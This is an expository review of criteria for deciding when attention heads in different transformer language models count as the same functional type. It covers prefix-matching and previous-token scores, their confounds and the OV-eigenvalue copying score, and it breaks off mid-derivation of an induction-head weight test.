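# Criteria for counting attention heads in different models as the same functional type

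## What an attention head does, and what can be compared between models

Most current language models use the transformer, a neural network design in which attention heads move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside trained networks, have named the heads that do a recognisable job, and often report heads with the same job in quite different models.

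Such reports bear on the universality hypothesis, which *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly as the claim that models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits. A circuit is a small group of components that together carry out one computation. Much practical work depends on whether the hypothesis is true. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a 2020 passage by Olah and colleagues on the two extremes. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each on its own.

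The hypothesis cannot be tested without a definition of "the same" for two heads. Almost all models will share heads under a loose criterion, but the same models may share hardly any under a strict one. The hypothesis also has weak, partial and strong versions, which need different evidence.

### How a head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from hundreds to tens of thousands. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running sum at a token's position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the sum into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

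A head has four weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a short query vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each position $j$ up to $i$ into a key of the same length $d_h$. The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

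$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

These weights, for all $i$ and $j$, form the attention pattern. The matrix $W_V$ then turns each $x_j$ into a value vector, $W_O$ maps the value back to the full width $d$, and the head adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes attention this way, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This form is useful because the four matrices occur only in pairs. The product $W_Q W_K^\top$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_V W_O$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

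Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separate, and they show that this has an odd consequence in one-layer models. If a head promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also promote "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This is because the head attends back to "keep" in both cases, and what it writes depends only on "keep". Two heads in different models can therefore match in where they attend but differ in what they write, or the reverse.

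Heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that earlier heads have already altered, so heads can build on each other. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies some information about the previous token into each token. The induction head can then attend to tokens whose predecessor matches the current token.

### The head types in this literature

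The following names recur in the literature on universality.

- A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it.
- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came next.
- A name-mover head attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output, for example "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".
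- An S-inhibition head operates on the same kind of sentence and reduces the name-mover heads' attention to the repeated name, here the subject (S) "John".
- A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is about to predict again, and lowers its logit.
- A successor head promotes the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" from "Monday".
- A retrieval head copies a relevant item from a long context into the output.
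- A head that rests on the first token puts most of its attention there on most text, and typically moves little information while it does so.

These definitions describe different things. "Previous-token" describes only attention, "successor" describes only output, and "S-inhibition" describes an effect on other heads. The usual definition of an induction head covers both attention and output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) requires that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). No single measurement can therefore identify every type on the list. The types also overlap, since an induction head often attends to the first token when there is no repetition to act on.

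### Why position and raw weights do not identify a head

Papers usually refer to a head by its coordinates, such as layer 3, head 1. The head number is arbitrary because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. Shuffling the heads of a layer, with all four matrices of each head moved together, changes nothing the model computes. Nothing in training therefore favors putting a given function at the same head number in every model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared one attention feature at matching coordinates in two models of equal size and found essentially no correlation.

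The layer number means more, because layers run in sequence and swapping two of them changes the computation. Even so, Trott found that previous-token heads in the smallest Pythia model tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random seed. Pythia is a family of open models, each released with several training runs.

Raw vectors are no better than indices. Suppose one doubles every query of a head and halves every key. The dot products stay the same, and so does the attention pattern, yet each query vector now looks twice as long. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the general rule. For any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$ of size $d_h \times d_h$, the replacements

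$$W_Q \to W_Q M,\quad W_K \to W_K M^{-\top},\quad W_V \to W_V N,\quad W_O \to N^{-1} W_O$$

leave both products as they were, because $M M^{-1}$ and $N N^{-1}$ cancel in the middle. Two heads can thus do exactly the same thing with query, key and value vectors that have no visible resemblance. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the QK and OV products as the canonical representation of a head.

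*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the only ways to change an attention layer's weights without changing its function are to reorder the heads and change their internal bases. One assumption is that no two heads in the layer have the same QK product. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* points out that heads can be decomposed linearly, so one head can become two with the same attention pattern, where one writes a share $\alpha$ of the original output and the other writes $1-\alpha$. The theorem's assumption excludes such pairs, but they matter for counting heads because one model may use a single head for a function that another model splits between two.

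The QK and OV products still cannot be compared entry by entry when the two heads are in different models. Both products act on residual-stream vectors, and the residual stream has no preferred axes. One can rotate it by any orthogonal matrix $G$ and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour (this is exact once the scaling weights of the normalisation layers have been folded into the adjacent matrices). Each head's QK product then becomes $G^\top W_Q W_K^\top G$, and the OV product changes in the same way. Li and Shen therefore estimate a rotation that aligns the two models' residual streams before they compare any heads.

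### What two models have in common

The way round all this is to compare quantities indexed by something outside the model, which in practice means text or tokens.

Attention patterns can be compared between models even when the models' internal coordinates differ. If two models read the same prompt and split it into the same tokens, each head's pattern is a table with the same rows and columns. Bali and colleagues chose patterns for this reason when they compared repeated training runs of one architecture. A pattern records only where a head attends, not what it writes or how much.

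Two token-to-token matrices can be computed for a head from the model's weights alone. They use the embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns tokens into vectors at the start, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The matrix $W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top$ gives the raw attention score between each pair of tokens. The matrix $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ gives the change in each token's logit when the head attends to a given token. Rotating the residual stream changes neither matrix, because the embedding and unembedding rotate too. A drawback is their size, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each matrix some 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues note. Outside the first layer, the matrices only partly describe what the head does, because it no longer acts on plain token embeddings.

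Researchers can also compare heads by their effects on the output. Ferrando and colleagues show that the final logits are a sum in which every head has its own term, so multiplying a head's output by the unembedding gives its direct contribution. Researchers can also ablate the head, or remove its contribution, and measure what changes. These two measurements can differ greatly for the same head. For example, a previous-token head that serves an induction head may contribute almost nothing to the logits directly, even though ablating it seriously damages the output.

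Models from different families can also differ in tokenizer, depth and number of heads. Different tokenizers cut a sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the attention patterns differ in shape and the rows of the token-to-token matrices don't line up. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) spreads each token's value over the characters it covers and compares character by character. For models of different depth, it sorts heads into ten bins by relative depth. If one model has twelve heads and another has thirty-two, the heads cannot all be paired one to one.

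Many recent models also use grouped attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. This makes heads in a group less separate than heads in an older model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that individual heads can trade places only within their group. Rotary encoding, a common way to encode position, rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the effective QK product varies with the distance between two tokens. Li and Shen acknowledge that this leaves less freedom to change a head's basis.

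Results from Maiorca and colleagues suggest that models can attend to the same words overall but divide that attention differently among their heads. In 67 open models, they measured the total attention each token receives, weighting each head's attention by the size of what it writes. The models ranked a document's tokens similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. The researchers then measured how the total divides among the heads, using ten depth bins. Within one model, two halves of the document set gave nearly the same division (0.99), but models of different architectures agreed far less (0.37). Ten bins is a coarse way to compare heads, and the figure doesn't describe any particular head.

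### Type assignment and pairwise matching

Researchers who claim that a kind of head recurs across models have usually relied on either type assignment or pairwise matching. In type assignment, they test each head in each model against one definition and count those that score above a threshold, without directly comparing heads from different models. In pairwise matching, they take a head from one model, compute its similarity to candidate heads in another, and keep the most similar, which requires no definition of the type.

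Matching procedures differ in whether a head can be matched more than once. Bali and colleagues pair each head with its best match in the same layer of the other model, so several heads can share a partner. To merge two models' weights, Li and Shen need a partner for every head, so they choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. This can force a poor match on some heads.

A made-up example shows how the two approaches can disagree. Models A and B have three induction heads each. The test text contains nine equally common situations in which the current token has occurred before. They combine three distances to the earlier occurrence (near, medium or far) with three kinds of token (name, number or other word). Model A divides the work among its heads by distance, and model B by kind of token. The table lists the heads that are active in each situation. An inactive head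 puts all its attention on the first token.

| Earlier occurrence | Name | Number | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | A1, B1 | A1, B2 | A1, B3 |
| Middling | A2, B1 | A2, B2 | A2, B3 |
| Far | A3, B1 | A3, B2 | A3, B3 |

Every head acts in three of the nine situations, so its prefix-matching score (the average attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence) is 3/9, or 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, type assignment gives three induction heads in each model.

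A1 and B1 both act on a nearby name, and both rest on the first token in four other situations, so they attend to the same place in five of the nine situations. The cosine similarity of their attention patterns (1 for identical patterns, 0 for patterns with nothing in common) is 5/9, or 0.56, and most of that comes from situations in which neither head is doing anything. All nine possible pairs have the same similarity. If a match requires 0.8, no heads match, and no one-to-one pairing is better than another.

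Both results are correct. The two models have the same type of head, and the three heads together cover the same nine situations, but no head in A has a counterpart in B. The results can also disagree in the opposite way, when two heads have nearly identical patterns but fit no written definition.

Trott treats meeting a functional definition as the minimal standard for calling components of two models the same. He lists other ways they might correspond: when they form during training, where they are in the model, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. He thinks agreement on these would strengthen the case but is not strictly necessary. The minimal standard seems sufficient for claiming that both models have induction heads, but not for someone who has found that removing head A1 stops model A from repeating recent text and wants to do the same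 to model B, where no single head performs that function.

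## Criteria based on where a head attends

Most claims that a head type recurs across models start from attention patterns. Running a model once on a text gives the patterns of all its heads, and a researcher can then measure how much of each head's attention falls where the type's definition predicts. This gives each head a score between 0 and 1, which can be compared across models if the test texts are comparable.

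### Positional heads

The simplest types attend to a fixed relative position. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and called a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or just after the current one. These heads could attend to the next token because they were in an encoder, which reads the whole source sentence at once. Heads in the language models discussed here can't attend to later tokens, so only the previous-token type can occur in them.

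Olsson and colleagues use an average instead. Their previous-token score is the mean weight from each token to the one before it, on a text of $T$ tokens drawn from the training distribution:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

The two measures can rank two heads differently. Suppose head P always puts 0.4 of its attention on the previous token and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens. Its largest weight is always on the previous token, so it is positional by Voita's rule, but its average score is only 0.4. Head Q puts all its attention on the previous token for 80% of tokens and on the first token for the other 20%. Its average score is 0.8, but it fails Voita's rule. The translation models had no heads like P, since every positional head had an average maximum weight above 0.8. Heads like Q seem quite likely in language models, where many heads attend to the first token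 when their function doesn't apply.

### The prefix-matching score

For induction heads the predicted target depends on the content of the text. The usual test text is a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching score for this two-copy case as

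$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-(n-1)}$$

Take the sequence A B C A B C, where $n = 3$. The sum runs over positions 4, 5 and 6, and the target is always $n - 1 = 2$ positions back. The second A (position 4) should attend to the first B (position 2), and the second B (position 5) to the first C (position 3). The second C (position 6) should attend to the second A (position 4), because that is the token that followed the first C. Here is an invented attention pattern for these three positions:

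| Attending from | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A | 5: B | 6: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 5: B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| 6: C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The three target weights are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, so the score is 2.10/3, or 0.70. In the last row, the head puts more attention on the first token than on the correct target, but the average can hide this because the other two weights are high.

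Published procedures differ. Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times after a start-of-sequence token, and average over 10 such examples. Their appendix describes the target as the tokens that "preceded" the repeated one, but their main text makes clear that they mean the token induction would predict next. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 tokens repeated twice, the default in TransformerLens, a widely used software library.

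Olsson and colleagues pair the prefix-matching score with a copying score because they define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying. To compute the copying score, they take a head's direct contribution to the logits on random tokens, subtract the mean, and discard the negative values. The score is the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Many later researchers compute only the prefix-matching score and call the highest-scoring heads induction heads.

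### How the test text changes the score

Olsson and colleagues use repeated sequences of random tokens to rule out another explanation for where a head attends. In ordinary text, a head could attend to an earlier word because that word would fit well in the next position, whether or not it had followed the current token before. In a random sequence, only the repetition makes one continuation more plausible than another.

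Small choices about the random text can still affect the scores. Olsson and colleagues note that without a start-of-sequence token, some heads that match prefixes on real data get anomalously low scores on the test sequences. They don't explain why, but possibly these heads attend to the start token by default and behave oddly when it is missing. If a researcher tested one model with a start token and another without, the models could therefore appear to have different head types only because of the test.

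A low prefix-matching score means different things at different sequence lengths. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens matches nothing, yet it scores 0.21 on A B C A B C, the average of its weights of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 at positions 4, 5 and 6. On 50 tokens repeated twice, the same head scores 0.014. This matters for small models in particular. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with contexts as short as 4 tokens, and when the test sequence would not fit, they shortened the repeated part to half the context. With a 4-token context, that leaves 2 tokens repeated twice, on which this head scores 0.29. They compare scores with a baseline for random attention, which seems necessary whenever the lengths differ.

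The number of samples probably matters less. Ten examples in the format of Olsson and colleagues already contain 750 tokens that repeat an earlier one. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, averaged over 25 sequences for extra robustness, where earlier work had used 5. More samples reduce the random error for heads close to a cut-off, but not a bias that every sample shares.

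Pouw and colleagues also tested whether random text gives misleading scores. Their model, SpiritLM, is Llama-2-7B further trained on mixed speech and text tokens. They computed prefix-matching scores on random sequences and on well-formed prompts, each containing sentences and their spoken versions. On the prompts, they found each token's earlier occurrence, measured the attention to the token after it, and compared this with the attention to a randomly chosen earlier token. The two methods gave a similar distribution of scores across heads. This supports the random-token test, though the evidence comes from one model and a rather specialised kind of prompt.

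The kind of token made more difference. The 50 highest-scoring heads on speech tokens and the 50 highest-scoring on text tokens had only 25 heads in common, so switching from one kind of token to the other would change half of the model's "induction heads". Speech and text differ more than English and French do, but a list of induction heads obtained on English tokens could have the same problem if the comparison model was trained mostly on code.

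### Heads that attend a fixed distance back

The formula above uses token positions but not the tokens themselves. Every target lies $n-1$ positions back, so a head that always attends $n-1$ positions back, whatever the tokens are, gets a perfect score. On A B C A B C, a head that always attends two positions back attends from position 4 to 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4. Its prefix-matching score is 1.0, higher than the 0.70 of the head in the table, although it would attend the same way on text without repetition.

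Averaging over more random sequences doesn't help, because the distance to the target is the same in all of them. Using four copies of each sequence instead of two doesn't help much either, because the targets are still at a fixed set of distances (24, 49 or 74 positions back for a 25-token sequence).

Varying the length of the repeated sequence solves this problem. On A B C D A B C D the target is three positions back, so the two-back head attends to the wrong token every time and scores 0, while a true induction head is unaffected. Checking the score for each length separately helps, because the two-back head would still average 0.33 across lengths 3, 4 and 5, enough to pass a threshold of 0.3. Another control is to measure attention $n-1$ positions back on random text with no repeat. An induction head should put almost no attention there, while a fixed-distance head puts as much as before.

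This confound is a real danger when $n$ is small, as in the 2-token and 4-token sequences that very short contexts require. It matters less at 50 tokens, because a language model seems unlikely to learn a head that attends exactly 49 tokens back, and the positional heads in Voita's models attended only to neighbouring tokens. A head with a broad preference for a range of distances is more plausible at that length, and it would score slightly higher as a result.

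Voita and colleagues already used a control of this kind for syntactic heads, which attend from a word to one with a particular grammatical relation to it. Because related words are often a typical distance apart, they compared each head with a baseline that always picks the most common relative position, and required the head to beat it by at least 10%. In their English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object chose the right word 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for getting from a noun to its adjective was right 74% of the time, but it missed the 10% margin because the baseline reached 72%.

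### Behavioural and mechanistic induction heads

If a head passes the test at every length, it looks up earlier occurrences of the current token, at least on random text. Passing does not show how it does so.

Alexandre Variengien's post *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that the term "induction head" is used with two definitions. Elhage and colleagues meant a mechanism that pairs an induction head with a previous-token head, which they found in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues instead define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They stated this change openly and made it because analysing weights is much harder in large models. Variengien objects that readers often take a high score in a large model as evidence for the two-head mechanism.

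The mechanism can differ in several ways while the score stays high. A head may match a longer prefix, so that it responds to X A … X A more strongly than to a repeated A alone. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that make a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens. Variengien also mentions "pointer arithmetic" in models with positional embeddings, where, roughly, an earlier head finds the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the next position. Varying the length of the repeat doesn't separate these cases, because all of them respond to the content of the text. Variengien notes that experiments at Redwood Research found that, even in the two-layer model, the heads use many more paths than the simple account describes.

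A harder problem is that repeated random tokens may make a head behave unusually. On such text, induction is one of the few strategies that help predict the next token. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things on natural text and "fall back" on induction when the text has no other patterns to use.

His example is from GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9) are name-mover heads, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. All four are in the top 10% of the model's heads on both prefix-matching and copying scores, yet the two types do different jobs at different stages of the circuit. The induction heads influence the name movers only through the S-inhibition heads.

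Heads 9.6 and 9.9 seem to be induction heads too, since they fully meet the definition, so a head with this label can also have others. This means we can learn less from a count. If a second model has as many induction heads as GPT-2 small, some of GPT-2 small's may also be name movers while the second model has no name movers.

The score can also miss heads. In a comment under the post, Variengien describes an experiment that replaced the distant context in one head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context by this measure but had low induction scores. He did not know whether they performed a form of induction that appears only on natural text or did something else.

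### Copying tokens and copying words

Random tokens also remove any structure larger than a token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) shows that this hides a second group of heads. Many words consist of several tokens; "windowpane", for example, may be "window", "p" and "ane". When a model is about to repeat such a word, some heads, which Feucht and colleagues call token induction heads, attend to its first token, as the standard definition predicts. Others, which they call concept induction heads, attend to its last token, where models tend to store information about the whole word.

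Both scores measure attention from $x'_n$, the position of the token just before the repeat is due. The next-token matching score is the average of $A[x'_n, r_1]$, where $r_1 \dots r_m$ is a random span that occurred earlier. The last-token matching score is the average of $A[x'_n, c_m]$, where $c_1 \dots c_m$ is a multi-token word or name. The next-token matching score is essentially the prefix-matching score. A head that attends only to the ends of words can score low on it, because a random sequence contains no words.

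In these formulas, $A$ is value-weighted attention, which is each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaled so that the results sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the start token, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on the target, where the length is 1. The products are 0.08 and 0.20, so the target's share rises from 0.20 to 0.71. Value-weighting makes sense if the goal is to measure what the head moves, but scores computed with it are not comparable to scores computed without it.

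Feucht and colleagues used interventions to find the two groups. They recorded a head's output in a run where the prompt contained a repeated sequence, inserted it into a run where the first half consisted of other tokens, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. The correct token was the next random token for token copying, and the second token of a multi-token word, one step further ahead, for concept copying. They reasoned that a head that promotes this second token is probably carrying the whole word.

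In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the heads at the top of the two rankings overlapped little. The two copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. However, OLMo and Pythia had more heads in common at the very top of the rankings than the Llama models did, and every model had a few heads that seem to do both kinds of copying. For example, head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B is the third-strongest token copier and also attends a good deal to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

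Their results also show that attention partly predicts copying in Llama-2-7B. The next-token matching score has a correlation of 0.63 with token copying, and the last-token matching score has a correlation of 0.44 with concept copying. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in copying between heads that attention accounts for, about 40% and 19% respectively. The matching scores are therefore good enough to find promising heads, but ranking any two heads by them would often put the pair in the wrong order.

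When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top token copiers in Llama-2-7B with their averages, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and find synonyms. With 32 token copiers removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Removing concept copiers damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Llama-3 and OLMo gave similar results, but in Pythia, removing token copiers hurt the semantic tasks too. Feucht and colleagues think the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on far less text, 0.3 trillion tokens against at least 2 trillion for the others. If so, "token induction head" refers to a separate function in the other three models but to a mixture of the two in Pythia.

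A head's label can also depend on when in training the head is measured. Some of the strongest concept induction heads in OLMo had high token copying scores earlier in training.

### Looser matches in middle layers

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a tool that displays each head's attention on a broad sample of text. Its induction score is the same average as before, but computed on a standard dataset instead of random repeats. The paper found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages, between antonyms, or between the first items of two lists. The induction score does not measure this looser matching because it counts only identical tokens as matches.

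One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later line in "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". There is no earlier "gleam", so this is not induction by the literal definition. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into features (directions in the model's activations that ideally each stand for one concept). The main contribution came from pairing a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted the token it was attending to, a line break, as a literal induction head would, and differed only in its QK circuit.

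Literal and loose induction heads are one type in a fairly clear sense, because both find a match, attend to what followed it, and copy that. They differ only in what counts as a match. It is less clear that finding a literal copier in one model and a rhyme head in another would support a claim that the models share a component.

Tokens can also be a poor guide to what a head is matching. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between places that do not belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head was harder to interpret in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia.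 When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to that "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With a score defined on pairs of tokens, the original attention would have counted as noise.

### Induction heads that choose between earlier occurrences

When a sequence appears twice, each token in the second copy has only one correct target. In real text, a word may have occurred ten times with a different follower each time, and the definition of an induction head doesn't specify which follower the head should attend to. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a row and looked at induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Heads 4 and 7 spread their attention over all the repetitions, and head 7 also attended to the tokens around the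 target.

How these preferences affect a head's score depends on the scoring method. The table gives the scores of three ideal induction heads on four copies of a random sequence, under three ways of treating multiple targets.

| The head attends to | Attention to all targets, summed | Latest target only | Average over every single target |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latest occurrence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
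| the first occurrence | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| all occurrences equally | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, the head that prefers the first occurrence is right in the second copy but wrong in the third and fourth, so it scores 1/3. The last column follows a literal reading of the description by Olsson and colleagues. Its scores can't exceed 0.5, because a token in the fourth copy has three targets and only one unit of attention to divide among them. With two copies, all nine entries would be 1.00, so the scores wouldn't distinguish the three heads.

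Saanum and Schulz also scrambled the third repetition, so that its word order no longer helped to predict what came next. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they presented three scrambled versions of the phrase three times each, in random order. Most of the induction heads preferred targets from the same version. Head 7 at first attended to all versions alike and picked out the right one only after about three repetitions, which Saanum and Schulz interpreted as a sign of learning within the prompt. Matching on several preceding tokens would be a simpler explanation for the preference for the right version, but it would not obviously explain the delay. The paper is short and covers only a few heads in one small model, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common they are.

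### When one label covers several functions

In some of the cases so far, a head applies one rule more broadly than the test can reveal, as the rhyme head does. In the others, a head has several unrelated behaviours, and the test detects only one.

Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 with unrelated behaviours. Earlier work had found that it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps to keep track of line width. On a broad sample of text, the head also attends from the second part of a year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776) and from the end of a long word to its beginning ("ability" to "interpret"). When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. In their examples, the year and word behaviours are both attention to the previous token, so the head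 would get a moderate previous-token score on text full of dates and long words, and a lower one on simple prose.

The opposite case is a head that earlier work had described as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also responded to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues guess that it has a single general function, something like finding the content the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to check against new examples.

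Testing on new examples seems the right standard for pattern criteria in general. If one description predicts where a head attends on text that the researcher didn't use to write it, the label covers one function for practical purposes. If the description works for random repeats but fails for repeated words, translations or dates, it covers only part of what the head does. This suggests comparing heads in different models by their scores on several kinds of text. Two heads with prefix-matching scores of 0.8 are better candidates for the same type if they also behave alike on multi-token words and attend most to the same occurrence when there are several earlier ones.

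### The case for pattern scores

A prefix-matching score is a quick way to find heads worth studying, though few researchers would claim that it settles what a head does. A few short runs can score every head in a model, whereas ablation takes a separate set of runs for each head. Olsson and colleagues computed their pattern scores for all 34 of their models, but carried out ablations only in the small ones because of the compute required.

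The scores also agree reasonably well with other measures. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially among the highest scorers. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measures computed from the weights. Aoyama and colleagues found such a high correlation between the prefix-matching score and a head's direct contribution to the correct logit that they mainly report the prefix-matching score. Pouw and colleagues found that removing the top prefix-matching heads did far more damage than removing random ones, although a clear pattern alone does not guarantee a causal role.

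The scores were less closely related in the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models on artificial data in which each token was independent of the one before. They found no induction heads in these models using the prefix-matching score. With other measures, they found partial induction-like behaviour when the data contained many repeats, so whether these models have induction heads depends on the measure.

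Variengien criticizes how people use the scores but calls them good signals for finding heads that process context. He thinks Olsson and colleagues kept the score continuous for this reason; they describe a continuum with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Retrieval heads and other types have their own pattern scores, and counting heads with any of these scores requires a cut-off.

As a screen, the score is better at limiting false positives than false negatives. If a name mover is listed as an induction head, a later test of its effects can show what else it does. But a researcher who tests only the top scorers in each model will miss a rhyme head or a concept induction head with a low score.

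## Criteria based on a head's weights

A researcher can work out much of what a head writes from its weights, without choosing a test text. But the weights give a very large matrix, and the researcher has to decide how to reduce it to a score.

### The full OV matrix and its eigenvalues

The full OV matrix is $M = W_E W_V W_O W_U$. Its row for a token $s$ gives the change in every token's logit when the head attends to $s$. If a head copies, the diagonal entries should be large, because attending to a token raises that token's logit.

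Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. They wanted to detect copying with a single number, so they used the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted mix of tokens that $M$ only scales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue therefore means, roughly, that the tokens in some set raise each other's logits. The set can be narrow, such as one word with and without a capital letter, or broad, such as all plural words. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so there are often two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words. Each token then raises the logits of its own set and lowers those of the other.

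The score divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the result is a real number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. A random matrix should score about 0, since positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying, which agreed with the researchers' own inspection of the matrices. The copying score of Olsson and colleagues is a different quantity.

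The score takes little compute even though $M$ has billions of entries. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can multiply the factors in the other order and get a $d_h \times d_h$ matrix, often 64 by 64. In that case $M$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, so the head cannot treat 50,000 tokens independently and will tend to treat similar tokens the same way.

Elhage and colleagues were not sure that they had the right definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Tokenization can also split the same word in different ways. The name "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the complete name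 and promote "alph". This copies the word, but through an off-diagonal matrix entry.

### The matching test for induction heads

An induction head must also attend to the right position. The token-to-token attention matrix, $W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top$, can't test for this because it compares the current token with the target token, not with the token before the target. The test must therefore include the weights of the previous-token head that the induction head relies on.

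Call the previous-token head $P$. At each position it writes the preceding token's embedding multiplied by its own OV product, $W_V^P W_O^P$. The induction head then builds its key from what $P$ wrote. Multiplying everything along this path gives

$$W_E\, W_Q W_K^\top \,(W_V^P W_O^P)^\top\, W_E^\top$$

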